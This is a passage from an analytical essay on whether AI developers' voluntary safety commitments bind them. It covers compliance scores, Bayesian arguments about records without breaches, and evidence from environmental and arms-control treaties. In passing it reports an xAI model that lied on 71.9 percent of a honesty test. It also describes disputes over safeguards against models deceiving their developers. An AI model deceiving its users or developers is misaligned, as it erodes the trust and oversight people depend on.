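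### How much they can show they have done

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had acted on the eight White House commitments of 2023, which concern testing, security, reporting and research. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and none depends on a model reaching a capability threshold. They then searched material available by the end of 2024 for documents in which the companies showed that they had done what each indicator described. The study covers 16 companies, including Apple, which joined the original 15 in July 2024.

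Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent (Apple) to 83 percent (OpenAI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon scored highest, each with at least 60 percent. The companies with the most advanced models thus tended to document their standing duties better than the rest. The scores don't show how much of this difference comes from being behind the frontier, because those six companies also belonged to an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, and had all signed in the first round.

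Companies scored worst on security for model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, including Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta and Nvidia, which have all also signed the Seoul commitments. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found insufficient public documentation. Some of the eleven do little model development, and a company with good security may have sound reasons not to describe it. The low average is therefore good evidence that the public could not tell whether companies had protected their weights, but only weak evidence that they had not.

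The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers a wider range of practices at nine companies. Staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

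Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. Zhipu scored 0.88, xAI 0.65 and Mistral 0.33, the lowest of the nine. None of the nine companies had run trials with human participants to measure the uplift from the flagship models under review. The reviewers criticized four of the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause.

Four of the nine companies had no published framework, and only two of those four had signed the Seoul commitments. This allows a rough comparison:

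- Mistral and Zhipu signed. On safety frameworks, Mistral received an F and Zhipu a D-.
- DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign. On safety frameworks, DeepSeek received an F and Alibaba Cloud a D-.

All four companies received an F on risk assessment, which covers the tests they have carried out rather than their stated intentions. Signing made no visible difference to these grades. The comparison is weak evidence, because it includes only four companies and because DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had made safety commitments in China. Still, it suggests that Mistral and Zhipu might have done about the same on these measures without the Seoul commitments.

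### Disclosure and conduct

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected to its grade, saying that the institute's approach penalizes open-source efforts such as its own. Because Mistral releases its models' weights, businesses decide how to fine-tune and deploy them and can build in the safety controls they need. The company added that letting a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else is also a risk. It sees open models that independent experts can examine as the check on that power.

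The reply is somewhat persuasive against particular indicators. Companies get credit on the index for stopping users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, but a company that releases its weights has little control over that. Outsiders can also test an open model without permission, and they may learn more that way than from a closed developer's own report.

The reply is much weaker at explaining why the framework is missing. A company sets thresholds and tests a model against them before release, while it alone controls the weights. Open release makes these steps more important, because a customer who can add safety controls can also remove them, and the company cannot recall the weights. Meta's framework includes open release among the forms of deployment the company considers when planning a model, so an open-weight developer can evidently write a framework.

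Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so a different panel might have graded Mistral more generously. But Mistral's lack of a published framework does not depend on the panel's opinions, and METR had also recorded it in December.

A more general objection is that outside scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. The scorers largely accept this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a commitment without publishing any evidence, and point out that only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to report publicly. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice and cannot verify what companies report about themselves. A careful company that publishes little can therefore score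 too low, and a careless one with well-written documents can score too high.

The objection is weaker for the Seoul signatories, because they promised to disclose. A signatory that tests its models thoroughly but reports nothing has still broken its duty to report, unless an exception for risk or commercial secrecy applies. Those exceptions could justify withholding details of a company's security, but it is hard to see how they could justify hiding whether the company has any thresholds or whether it tested a model before release.

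The objection holds for the duty to test. Some developers behind the frontier, such as Amazon, report on their tests, but a company that reports nothing may have run excellent tests or none. Mistral's F for risk assessment is compatible with either, and the company did not answer the survey in which it could have described its tests.

Under its new enforcement powers, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations, so it need not rely only on what they publish. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that this access will not be enough. Developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, not the Seoul commitments, so it cannot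 use them to get test results from a signatory that offers no model in Europe. In that case, the public depends on what the company chooses to publish.

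## What does a record without breaches show?

The hypothetical company has never broken its promise to add safeguards or stop. If none of its models has reached a capability threshold, it would have the same record whether it meant to keep the promise or to drop it as soon as it became inconvenient. Standing duties do not raise this problem, since several years of published test results are evidence that a company tests its models.

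### A condition that never comes true

In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. When A is false, the statement counts as true, and logicians call it vacuously true. A company that promised to withhold any model able to guide an amateur through making a weapon, and that never built one, has kept its promise vacuously. It would also have kept the opposite promise, to release any such model at once.

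People do not ordinarily count a conditional promise or order as kept just because its condition was never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* gives the example of a doctor who tells a nurse to change a patient's dressing in the morning if the patient is still alive. The nurse smothers the patient. On the logician's reading he has carried out the order, since the "if" part is false, but hardly anyone would agree. The entry adds that someone who promises to see a doctor if a pain gets worse does not break the promise when the pain gets better, even if he would never have gone. A promise whose condition is never met is more like a question on a form that asks people with children how many they have, which a childless person answers "not applicable". A list of kept and broken promises should likewise mark a company far below every threshold as "not applicable".

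People who ask whether a commitment binds usually want to know what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. That is a disposition, and a disposition can exist without ever showing. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis mentions an irascible man, someone who would become angry if provoked. If nobody provokes him for years, his neighbors cannot tell him from a patient man.

Lewis rejects the simple view that having a disposition just means one would respond in a certain way, because a disposition can disappear under the conditions that would reveal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a live wire attached to a device that makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. Philosophers call such cases finkish. A promise to pause would be finkish if a company meant it while the thresholds were distant but withdrew it as a model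 approached them.

The same entry also describes the reverse case, a foam dish that is not fragile but would still break if struck, because a man who hates the sound of foam would tear it apart. Similarly, a company that does not intend to keep its promise might add the promised safeguards because its insurer insisted. Its record would then look like that of a company that keeps its word.

### How far a clean record should change an estimate

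Suppose a reliable company breaks a threshold-triggered duty on 5 percent of the occasions when the duty applies, and an unreliable one on 60 percent. An outsider does not know which kind the hypothetical company is and initially considers both equally likely. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the outsider can learn from a clean record.

Let q be the probability that one of the company's models reached a threshold during the period, which depends mainly on the margin. Let d be the probability that outsiders detect a breach if one occurs, and b the company's breach rate. Outsiders see a breach only if a model reached a threshold, the company broke its duty and somebody found out. Therefore

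P(clean record) = 1 − q × d × b.

At even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a company with a clean record is reliable:

P(reliable, given a clean record) = (1 − 0.05qd) / [(1 − 0.05qd) + (1 − 0.6qd)].

| Chance of reaching a threshold (q) | Chance of detecting a breach (d) | Clean record if reliable | Clean record if unreliable | Probability that the company is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
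| 0 | Any | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 99.75% | 97% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 97.5% | 70% | 58% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 40% | 70% |

If a company has no chance of having reached a threshold (q is zero), both kinds of company are certain to have a clean record, so the record leaves the estimate at 50 percent. A 5 percent chance barely changes the estimate. Even if the duty certainly applied once and outsiders would certainly have noticed a breach, the estimate rises only to 70 percent, because an unreliable company still keeps its promise 40 percent of the time. The formula contains q and d only as a product, so the estimate is the same for a company that certainly reached a threshold but had a 5 percent chance of being caught in any breach as for one that had a 5 percent chance of reaching a threshold but would certainly have been caught.

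Waiting helps less than one might expect. If the company makes ten releases, each with an independent 5 percent chance of reaching a threshold, and outsiders would detect any breach, a clean record raises the estimate from 50 percent to about 57 percent. The increase comes entirely from the possibility that a model reached a threshold and the company dealt with it properly. An outsider who learned that no model had reached one would return to 50 percent.

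Medical researchers face the same two unknowns when a trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, which corresponds to d, and how many patients they studied and for how long, which corresponds roughly to q.

A hospital record with no deaths can be misleading. *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*, by Dimick and Welch, used national Medicare data on five dangerous operations to find hospitals where no patient had died of a given operation between 1997 and 1999. In 2000, these hospitals did no better than the others on four of the operations. On the fifth, removal of pancreatic cancer, they did worse, losing 11.2 percent of patients against 8.7 percent elsewhere. Small numbers are a likely explanation. A hospital with a true death rate of 8.7 percent that performed only five such operations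 in three years would have a 63 percent chance of recording no deaths. A clean record is even weaker evidence for a developer that has never reached a threshold, since it resembles a hospital that has never performed the operation.

When the record adds nothing, the estimate depends entirely on what the outsider believed beforehand. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that analysts who have observed no events should build all their available information into the prior, partly because different priors designed to be neutral can give conflicting advice. For a developer behind the frontier, much of that information concerns standing duties. If a company never published its promised framework, an outsider has some reason to start below even odds. This inference is limited, because a company that keeps easy promises may still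 abandon harder ones.

### How many occasions would be enough

Statisticians can also set a limit on the breach rate without choosing a prior. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. In the present case, patients become triggered occasions, meaning occasions on which a model reaches a threshold and the duty applies. If a company breaks its duty with the same independent probability π on each occasion, the chance of n occasions without a breach is (1 − π)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of π at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

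(1 − π)^n = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Triggered occasions without a breach (n) | 95% upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | No bound |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

A company that has had no occasion to keep or break its duty is certain to have a clean record, so that record rules out no breach rate. A company that has kept its duty once could still have a breach rate of 90 percent. Three clean occasions do not rule out the unreliable company's rate of 60 percent, but four do. At this standard of confidence, it takes 59 clean occasions to show that a company is about as good as the reliable one. When the number of occasions, n, is larger, the highest breach rate that a clean record does not rule out is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who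 may otherwise assume an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

These bounds assume that outsiders detect every breach. If they detect only half, the bound on the true rate doubles, and ten occasions with no detected breach rule out only rates above 52 percent. Treating the occasions as independent also favors companies, because a company that added a cheap filter to one model may behave differently when the next model is worth far more and the only adequate safeguard is to withhold it.

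Even the leading developers have had few clearly separate occasions to apply their commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold. Anthropic activated its level 3 protections in May 2025 for the second reason. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, as having reached its "High" level for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. OpenAI was already treating its recent models as High in biology and deploying them with a common set of safeguards. Counting each of these models as a separate occasion would exaggerate the evidence, because a company that has built safeguards once can reuse them with little extra work.

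### Why breach counts favor untested developers

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex also led The Midas Project, a watchdog group, to accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the case might become the first test of SB 53, the California law. The dispute concerned safeguards against misalignment, which protect against a model deceiving its developer or working against it. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project argued that the model's High rating should have triggered these safeguards and that OpenAI's own safety report acknowledged its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act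 autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards.

Nobody has the authority to settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale, so even the number of breaches is uncertain. The dispute could arise only because OpenAI had a model near a threshold, a framework specific enough to argue about, and a published report that a watchdog could compare with the framework. A developer with none of these cannot face the same accusation.

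Every case in Gallagher's account concerns OpenAI, Google, xAI or Anthropic. They include accusations that Google released a much stronger model without publishing a new risk evaluation and that Anthropic wrote a thinner framework to satisfy SB 53. Gallagher does not rank the companies, but ranking the Seoul signatories by fewest cases would place Cohere and Mistral above all four, although neither was known to have published a framework with capability thresholds.

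An invented example shows how far the ranking can go wrong:

| Company | Share of triggered duties it breaks | Triggered occasions | Expected breaches | Expected breaches per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 5% | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Developer close behind | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Developer far behind | 60% | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |

Ranking companies by expected breaches makes the most reliable one look worst and the one that has never faced a test look best. Dividing by the number of tests each company has faced puts the two tested companies in the right order, but it can't give a rate for the third, which has faced none.

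Scores based on positive evidence tend to rank companies in the opposite order, as the scores from the Future of Life Institute and from Wang and colleagues did. With these methods, a company cannot earn a high score by having nothing to report.

Breach counts also miss promises that a company withdraws before they apply. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in an update to its policy that *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the most significant so far. If Anthropic later continues development where the old policy would have required a pause, that will not count as a breach. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

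### Duties that should cost nothing yet

A defender of capability-threshold commitments can accept this reasoning and answer that a commitment that requires little in its early years is working as intended. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky counts it as a merit that his example commitment would reduce the risk "without affecting models lacking the tripwire capability". Restrictions on weak models would burden developers and users without preventing a catastrophe. A shipowner's promise to launch the lifeboats if the ship sinks is not empty just because the ship is still afloat.

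Karnofsky also expects such promises to do some good before a model reaches the threshold. A company that forecasts when its model will reach it can work backward from that date and hire the people it will need. He cites Anthropic's statement that its security team and several other teams had to grow quickly to have a reasonable chance of finishing the level 3 protections in time.

This is a good defense of the design, and it means that a commitment that requires little today does not prove bad faith. But the record without breaches is still uninformative. Better evidence would be preparation that outsiders can inspect, such as safeguards the company has already tried on a weaker model, a dated forecast of when it will need them, and a budget. It is similarly hard to tell deliberate slack from an empty promise in treaties whose targets were easy to meet.

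Anthropic provides some evidence that preparation can happen. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the company's models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) better on certain dangerous topics than they would have without something like its policy. For this, departments with other priorities had to build filters into the company's products, handle complaints about false alarms and decide which customers could have exemptions. Karnofsky worked on the policy at Anthropic, so he is not neutral, but he is frank about its failures. When the company turned to the next level of protections, he found that the urgency had gone because the goals seemed out of reach. His account suggests that a threshold promise changes conduct most when the safeguards are ambitious but achievable. However, Anthropic had many employees who cared about the risks,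 and a developer behind the frontier would have to show that its own promise had prompted similar work.

### Staying below a threshold by choice

The Bayesian example treats reaching a threshold as something that happens to a company, but a company might deliberately stay below one, for instance by removing material on chemical and biological weapons from its training data. Karnofsky's primer notes that the developer may not find all the material, that the model may become worse at chemistry and biology in general, and that the removal has to be complete before an expensive training run begins. A company that accepted these drawbacks to avoid a threshold would be changing its conduct because of the commitment, even though the duty to add safeguards never took effect.

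In that case, the company's position below the threshold would be evidence of its reliability. Suppose that 80 percent of reliable companies stay below the threshold, but only 40 percent of unreliable ones do. An outsider who learns that a company is below it should then raise the probability that the company is reliable from 50 to 67 percent. If instead almost every company is below the threshold because it lacks chips and money, the shares might be 90 and 88 percent, and the probability would rise only to 51 percent. The argument therefore depends on why the company is below the threshold, and many developers behind the frontier would presumably catch up if they could afford to.

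To get credit for restraint, a company would need a dated record of the decision, evidence that it could have built the more dangerous model, and some account of what it gave up. An informal assurance is much weaker evidence. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalls Anthropic employees describing the scaling policy as an explicit commitment, unlike any vague promises not to push AI capabilities forward.

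Outsiders would also have to check that the model is really below the threshold, since a company can influence its own measurements. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the old policy would otherwise have required a damaging pause. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgments as a result. xAI's framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK, a limit on behavior rather than ability. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later xAI model scored 49 percent. Outsiders cannot tell from that score alone whether the model was more honest or xAI had aimed for a score just under the limit.

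### The price of breaking a public promise

A promise that requires nothing now may still make bad conduct harder later. Karnofsky says the original scaling policies did not need to be ironclad, because a company would work to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had publicly linked to safety. Employees can quote the promise in internal arguments, as can customers and journalists in public.

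Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment gives some idea of how hard it is to drop a public commitment. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and the company made it after a year of what he calls very effortful work. Critics, including Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, then asked how far the company had broken its word. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions and specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. On either view, the public promise made the change slower and more awkward but did not prevent it. Karnofsky predicts that a company that made such a commitment only to look good will probably just abandon it once it "would clearly bite".

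Whether the price deters a company depends on how much it would gain by breaking the promise and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose that withholding a model would cost the hypothetical company $50 million, and that a publicly known breach would cost it $100 million in lost customers. If outsiders are certain to find out, the company does better to keep its promise. If the chance that they find out is one in four, the expected cost of a breach is only $25 million, and the company gains by breaking its promise. Developers behind the frontier usually attract less scrutiny than the leaders, so the deterrent may be weakest for them. The legal penalty adds little even for the leaders. Gallagher compares SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

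The most convincing evidence for this argument would be the company having given up revenue to keep a public promise, even one unrelated to thresholds. Contracts that let customers leave or claim damages after a breach would also support it, as would protection for employees who report one. Zhipu signed at Seoul, but the Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at the company. The institute gave both Zhipu and Mistral an F for governance and accountability.

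## What happened under treaties and industry codes whose targets were easy to meet?

Governments kept most of the treaties they signed, usually without any threat of punishment, and in the 1990s scholars of international relations disagreed about what this showed. Some took it as evidence that rules work without enforcement, while others suspected that the rules were easy to meet. To settle the matter, researchers had to estimate what governments would have done without the treaties.

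### Why governments keep their treaties

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states tend to keep their agreements. Officials save effort by following an established rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages each time. Governments also negotiate treaties that suit their interests, and they feel some obligation to obey the law.

The two lawyers thought that states that fail to comply with a treaty are rarely cheating on purpose. More often, in their view, the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or expertise to comply, or the required changes take time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce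 the figures without technical help. On this view, the remedy is assistance and clearer rules rather than punishment.

Chayes and Chayes called the tendency of states to comply an assumption rather than a finding, because nobody can count every occasion on which a state obeys a rule. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the violations against the compliance. They also distinguished compliance from success. Members of the international whaling convention fully observed its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

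Ambiguity might likewise excuse some Seoul signatories that have not published a framework, but lack of capacity is a weaker excuse because other developers behind the frontier published theirs. Chayes and Chayes also observe that governments often forgive late reports as technical lapses because reporting is not central to most treaties. It is much more central for an AI developer that has only standing duties in force.

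### Depth of cooperation

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but denied that this showed enforcement was unnecessary. They compared treaties to the programs of school orchestras. In their example, a school board member hears equally few mistakes at concerts in two districts, although one has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music, so she can't learn much from counting mistakes without considering how hard the pieces are.

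States likewise choose which treaties to make, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Chayes and Chayes had treated this choice as a reason to expect compliance, while Downs and colleagues thought it explained why compliance proved so little.

Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation" to mean how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country would emit 80 units of pollution with no treaty. A limit of 50 has a depth of 30 units, while a limit of 90 has no depth because the country can comply without changing anything. Since nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the treaty, they suggest using either the level when the states signed or a projection of the earlier trend as a rough estimate.

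A model of tariffs shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them equally. Each can gain for a while by breaking the agreement, and the other can respond by suspending it for a number of periods. With the values chosen for the model, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to support a 5 percent cut in tariffs. Even the threat of permanent suspension supports a cut of only about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

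Some arms control treaties set targets that were easy to meet. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at about the numbers already in place or under construction. The later SALT II treaty required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, which closely matched both countries' existing plans. Later treaties required much larger cuts with little formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist, but doubt that the cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet political system that would have built the weapons had collapsed.

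Rules on oil tankers are a closer parallel to standing duties. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships discharged from three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. This requirement was demanding, because the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet nearly every owner installed them. An inspector in port could see whether a ship had the equipment, whether or not it had spilled any oil. Officials could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

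Downs and colleagues objected to using high compliance with shallow treaties as evidence that states would keep more demanding ones without enforcement, but they did not regard shallow treaties as worthless. They also acknowledged that changes in technology, prices and ideas can make a demanding agreement easier to keep.

### The sulfur protocol

In the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, 21 countries agreed to cut sulfur dioxide emissions, a cause of acid rain, by 30 percent from their 1980 levels by 1993. The parties met the target. Countries that already expected to burn less coal, or burn it more cleanly, had more reason to ratify, but early statistical studies treated ratification almost as if it were random when they credited the protocol with at least part of the reduction.

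*Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) estimated the effect of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulfur emissions, accounting for other influences on emissions and for the fact that countries chose whether to ratify. Emissions fell significantly in the ratifying countries, but the protocol had no discernible effect. On this estimate, these countries could have met their targets without doing anything they would not have done anyway.

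Later research using a different method contradicts this estimate. It compared the ratifying countries with synthetic controls, which are weighted mixes of countries outside the agreement. Each mix is chosen to match a member's emissions before the agreement began, and is then used to estimate what that member would have emitted without it. Ten years after the protocol, the ratifying countries emitted on average 22 percent less sulfur dioxide than their synthetic controls. That would be a substantial effect for a treaty without penalties, although the result depends on whether the outside countries would have continued to resemble the members. The two methods lead to different conclusions about whether the protocol changed anything, even though both start from the same record of full compliance.

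### Cuts in CFCs before and after Montreal

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the century. According to Downs and colleagues, most of the emissions cuts came before the protocol was ratified.

*The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) tested whether countries made the emission cuts of the late 1980s out of self-interest. In its model, each government cuts emissions only as far as its own country benefits, taking other countries' actions as given. Cuts should then rise roughly in a straight line with national income, after allowing for differences in what countries want. The data fitted this pattern. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone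 Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found a serious weakness in the data. Many of the emission figures were estimates filled in for missing values, and they overstated the cuts relative to what countries had reported to the United Nations. The estimation also seemed to have created a link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UN figures, the linear relationship no longer held. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments had acted on the figures available at the time, and that stockpiling could distort the UN data. This is a reason to use the original figures, but a result that disappears when the data change is weak support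 for the claim that the first targets required nothing new.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, estimated how CFC production varied with income per person in about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, when governments were managing the problem separately. Production rose with income until a country reached about $16,000 per person in 1986 prices, then began to fall. Most of the world was poorer than that. Swanson and Mason projected this pattern forward and calculated that, without the protocol, production would have tripled over the next fifty years.

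The fifty-year projection rests on only thirteen years of data and assumes that governments would have kept behaving as they had before 1988. Stronger evidence that CFCs destroy ozone appeared soon after the signing, and the manufacturer Du Pont announced in early 1988 that it would phase them out. Some countries would presumably have acted on this without a treaty. The two sets of results are still compatible, because an agreement can start with little depth and gain much more later. Murdoch and Sandler studied the early cuts, while Swanson and Mason compared their projection with a protocol that governments had tightened from a 50 percent cut to a complete phaseout.

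The choice of 1986 as the baseline created a separate problem, because higher production before the limits took effect meant higher limits. World production of the two main CFCs fell by 3.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by 6.15 percent a year from 1983 to 1987, while governments negotiated. Three years of growth at that rate raises production by about 20 percent, so halving it from the higher level permits about 20 percent more production than halving it from the lower level. In *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) modeled how American producers and those elsewhere responded to each other, allowing for economic growth and oil prices, and found evidence that producers raised output in anticipation of the limits. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the negotiating period had only five annual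 observations.

### Russia and Ukraine under Kyoto

Slack is much easier to estimate for Russia and Ukraine under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Each country promised that its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 would not exceed its 1990 level. Their heavy industry had shrunk after the collapse of the Soviet Union, so their emissions were already far below that level when negotiators agreed on the targets. In 2008–2012, Russia emitted roughly a third less than it had in 1990, and Ukraine emitted less than half of its 1990 level.

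Emissions at the time of signing, the first of the two estimates that Downs and colleagues suggest, are enough to show that Russia's target required no cuts, so no statistical model is needed. Russia's compliance therefore doesn't show whether it would have closed a power station to meet a target. Canada, whose emissions were well above its demanding target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol, so a count of broken promises would make Russia look like the more dependable partner.

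Russia and Ukraine could easily meet their Kyoto targets, but they still had a possible reward for cutting emissions further, because they could sell unused allowances to countries that needed more. An AI developer whose models remain below a capability threshold has nothing similar to sell.

### Who chooses to sign

Researchers can compare members with outsiders, but the two groups may have differed before anyone signed. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined this problem using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Governments that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. Beth Simmons had earlier found that governments that accepted it were more likely to keep payments open.

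As an invented example, suppose that 90 percent of governments that accept the article keep payments open, compared with 60 percent of the rest. If 85 percent of those that accepted would have kept payments open anyway, the promise accounts for only 5 points of the 30-point gap. The other 25 points reflect screening, meaning that the treaty attracted governments already inclined to comply.

A researcher can adjust for differences recorded in the data, such as income, but a finance minister's private determination to keep markets open isn't recorded there. Von Stein used a statistical model that also tried to account for such unobserved reasons for signing, and found that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

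Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection was a real problem but rejected von Stein's conclusion. A treaty can attract governments that are already willing to comply and also constrain them later, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. They also objected that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about the statistical distribution of the unobserved factors. They preferred matching, which compares each government that signed with similar ones that did not, and again found an effect. However, matching cannot pair governments on motives that nobody has recorded. Whichever estimate is better, a company that signs a commitment because it already cares about safety may still find it harder to stop caring after signing.

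In the chemical industry, selection seems to have worked in the opposite direction. The American industry's trade association adopted the Responsible Care program in the late 1980s, after the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India damaged public trust. Members agreed to follow codes of good practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government to estimate how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They then tracked members and non-members against that standard.

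Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. This comparison used non-members to estimate what members would have done without the program, so it could understate the program's effect if non-members copied its practices. Still, this case is the closest to the Seoul commitments, because companies made voluntary promises about how to manage risk and faced no real penalty for neglecting them. It also shows that a promise can fail to change conduct even when there is plenty of room for improvement, since the members with above-average pollution had not already done everything the codes were meant to achieve.

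### What carries over to AI developers

The treaty research applies most directly to standing duties. A promise to publish a framework by February 2025 resembles a promise to cut sulfur by 1993, because both have a date and an outsider can ask what the signatory would have done without the promise. But there is much less evidence on AI developers. Environmental researchers had many years of emissions figures from before and after each treaty, while there are only twenty Seoul signatories and no comparable annual data on their safety work.

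It is also unclear whether those twenty companies were more or less cautious than others before they signed. Some leading developers had written frameworks before Seoul, so the commitments may have attracted companies already inclined to take precautions. If so, comparing signatories with non-signatories would make the commitments look more effective than they are. Other companies may have joined to improve their reputations, as the more polluting chemical companies perhaps did, and the comparison would then make the commitments look less effective than they are. Two signatories and two non-signatories received similar grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, which could mean either that the commitments had no effect or that selection hid a real one.

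Countries had to agree with one another on 1986 as the CFC baseline, but an AI developer writes its own thresholds and can test its models before setting them. If the hypothetical company sets its threshold comfortably above the model it plans to release next year, its choice of wording would create slack like that in Russia's target, although Russia's slack came mainly from an economic collapse.

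The comparison with Kyoto fails on timing because Russia's target applied to five fixed years, while a threshold-triggered duty has no such end date. Russia's emissions were at two-thirds of the 1990 level, and at 3 percent annual growth they would have taken almost fourteen years to reach the limit. AI developers are trying to make their models more capable, and in the earlier invented example, the company's best model passed the capability threshold in the third year. The promise to add safeguards required nothing new of the company in the first year, but by the third it might have required the company to withhold its most valuable product.

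Governments had to negotiate new terms to make the Montreal Protocol more demanding. A capability threshold can become more demanding without any change to its text, because the developer's models improve. Developers can also weaken their thresholds on their own, since each Seoul signatory may revise its own framework. By contrast, Russia could have left the Kyoto Protocol but could not have rewritten its own target.

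## How far below the thresholds are these developers' models?

Anyone could calculate Russia's margin under the Kyoto Protocol by subtracting its emissions from its target. Few developers behind the frontier publish test results that would allow a similar calculation for a capability threshold. The view that threshold commitments require no sacrifice from these developers therefore rests on the assumption that a company whose models are weaker than its rivals' must also be far below every threshold.

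### Distance behind the frontier and distance below a threshold

A model's distance behind the frontier depends on what other companies have built, while its margin depends on the threshold its own developer has set. If a single test measured everything, then

margin = distance behind the frontier − amount by which the leading model exceeds the threshold.

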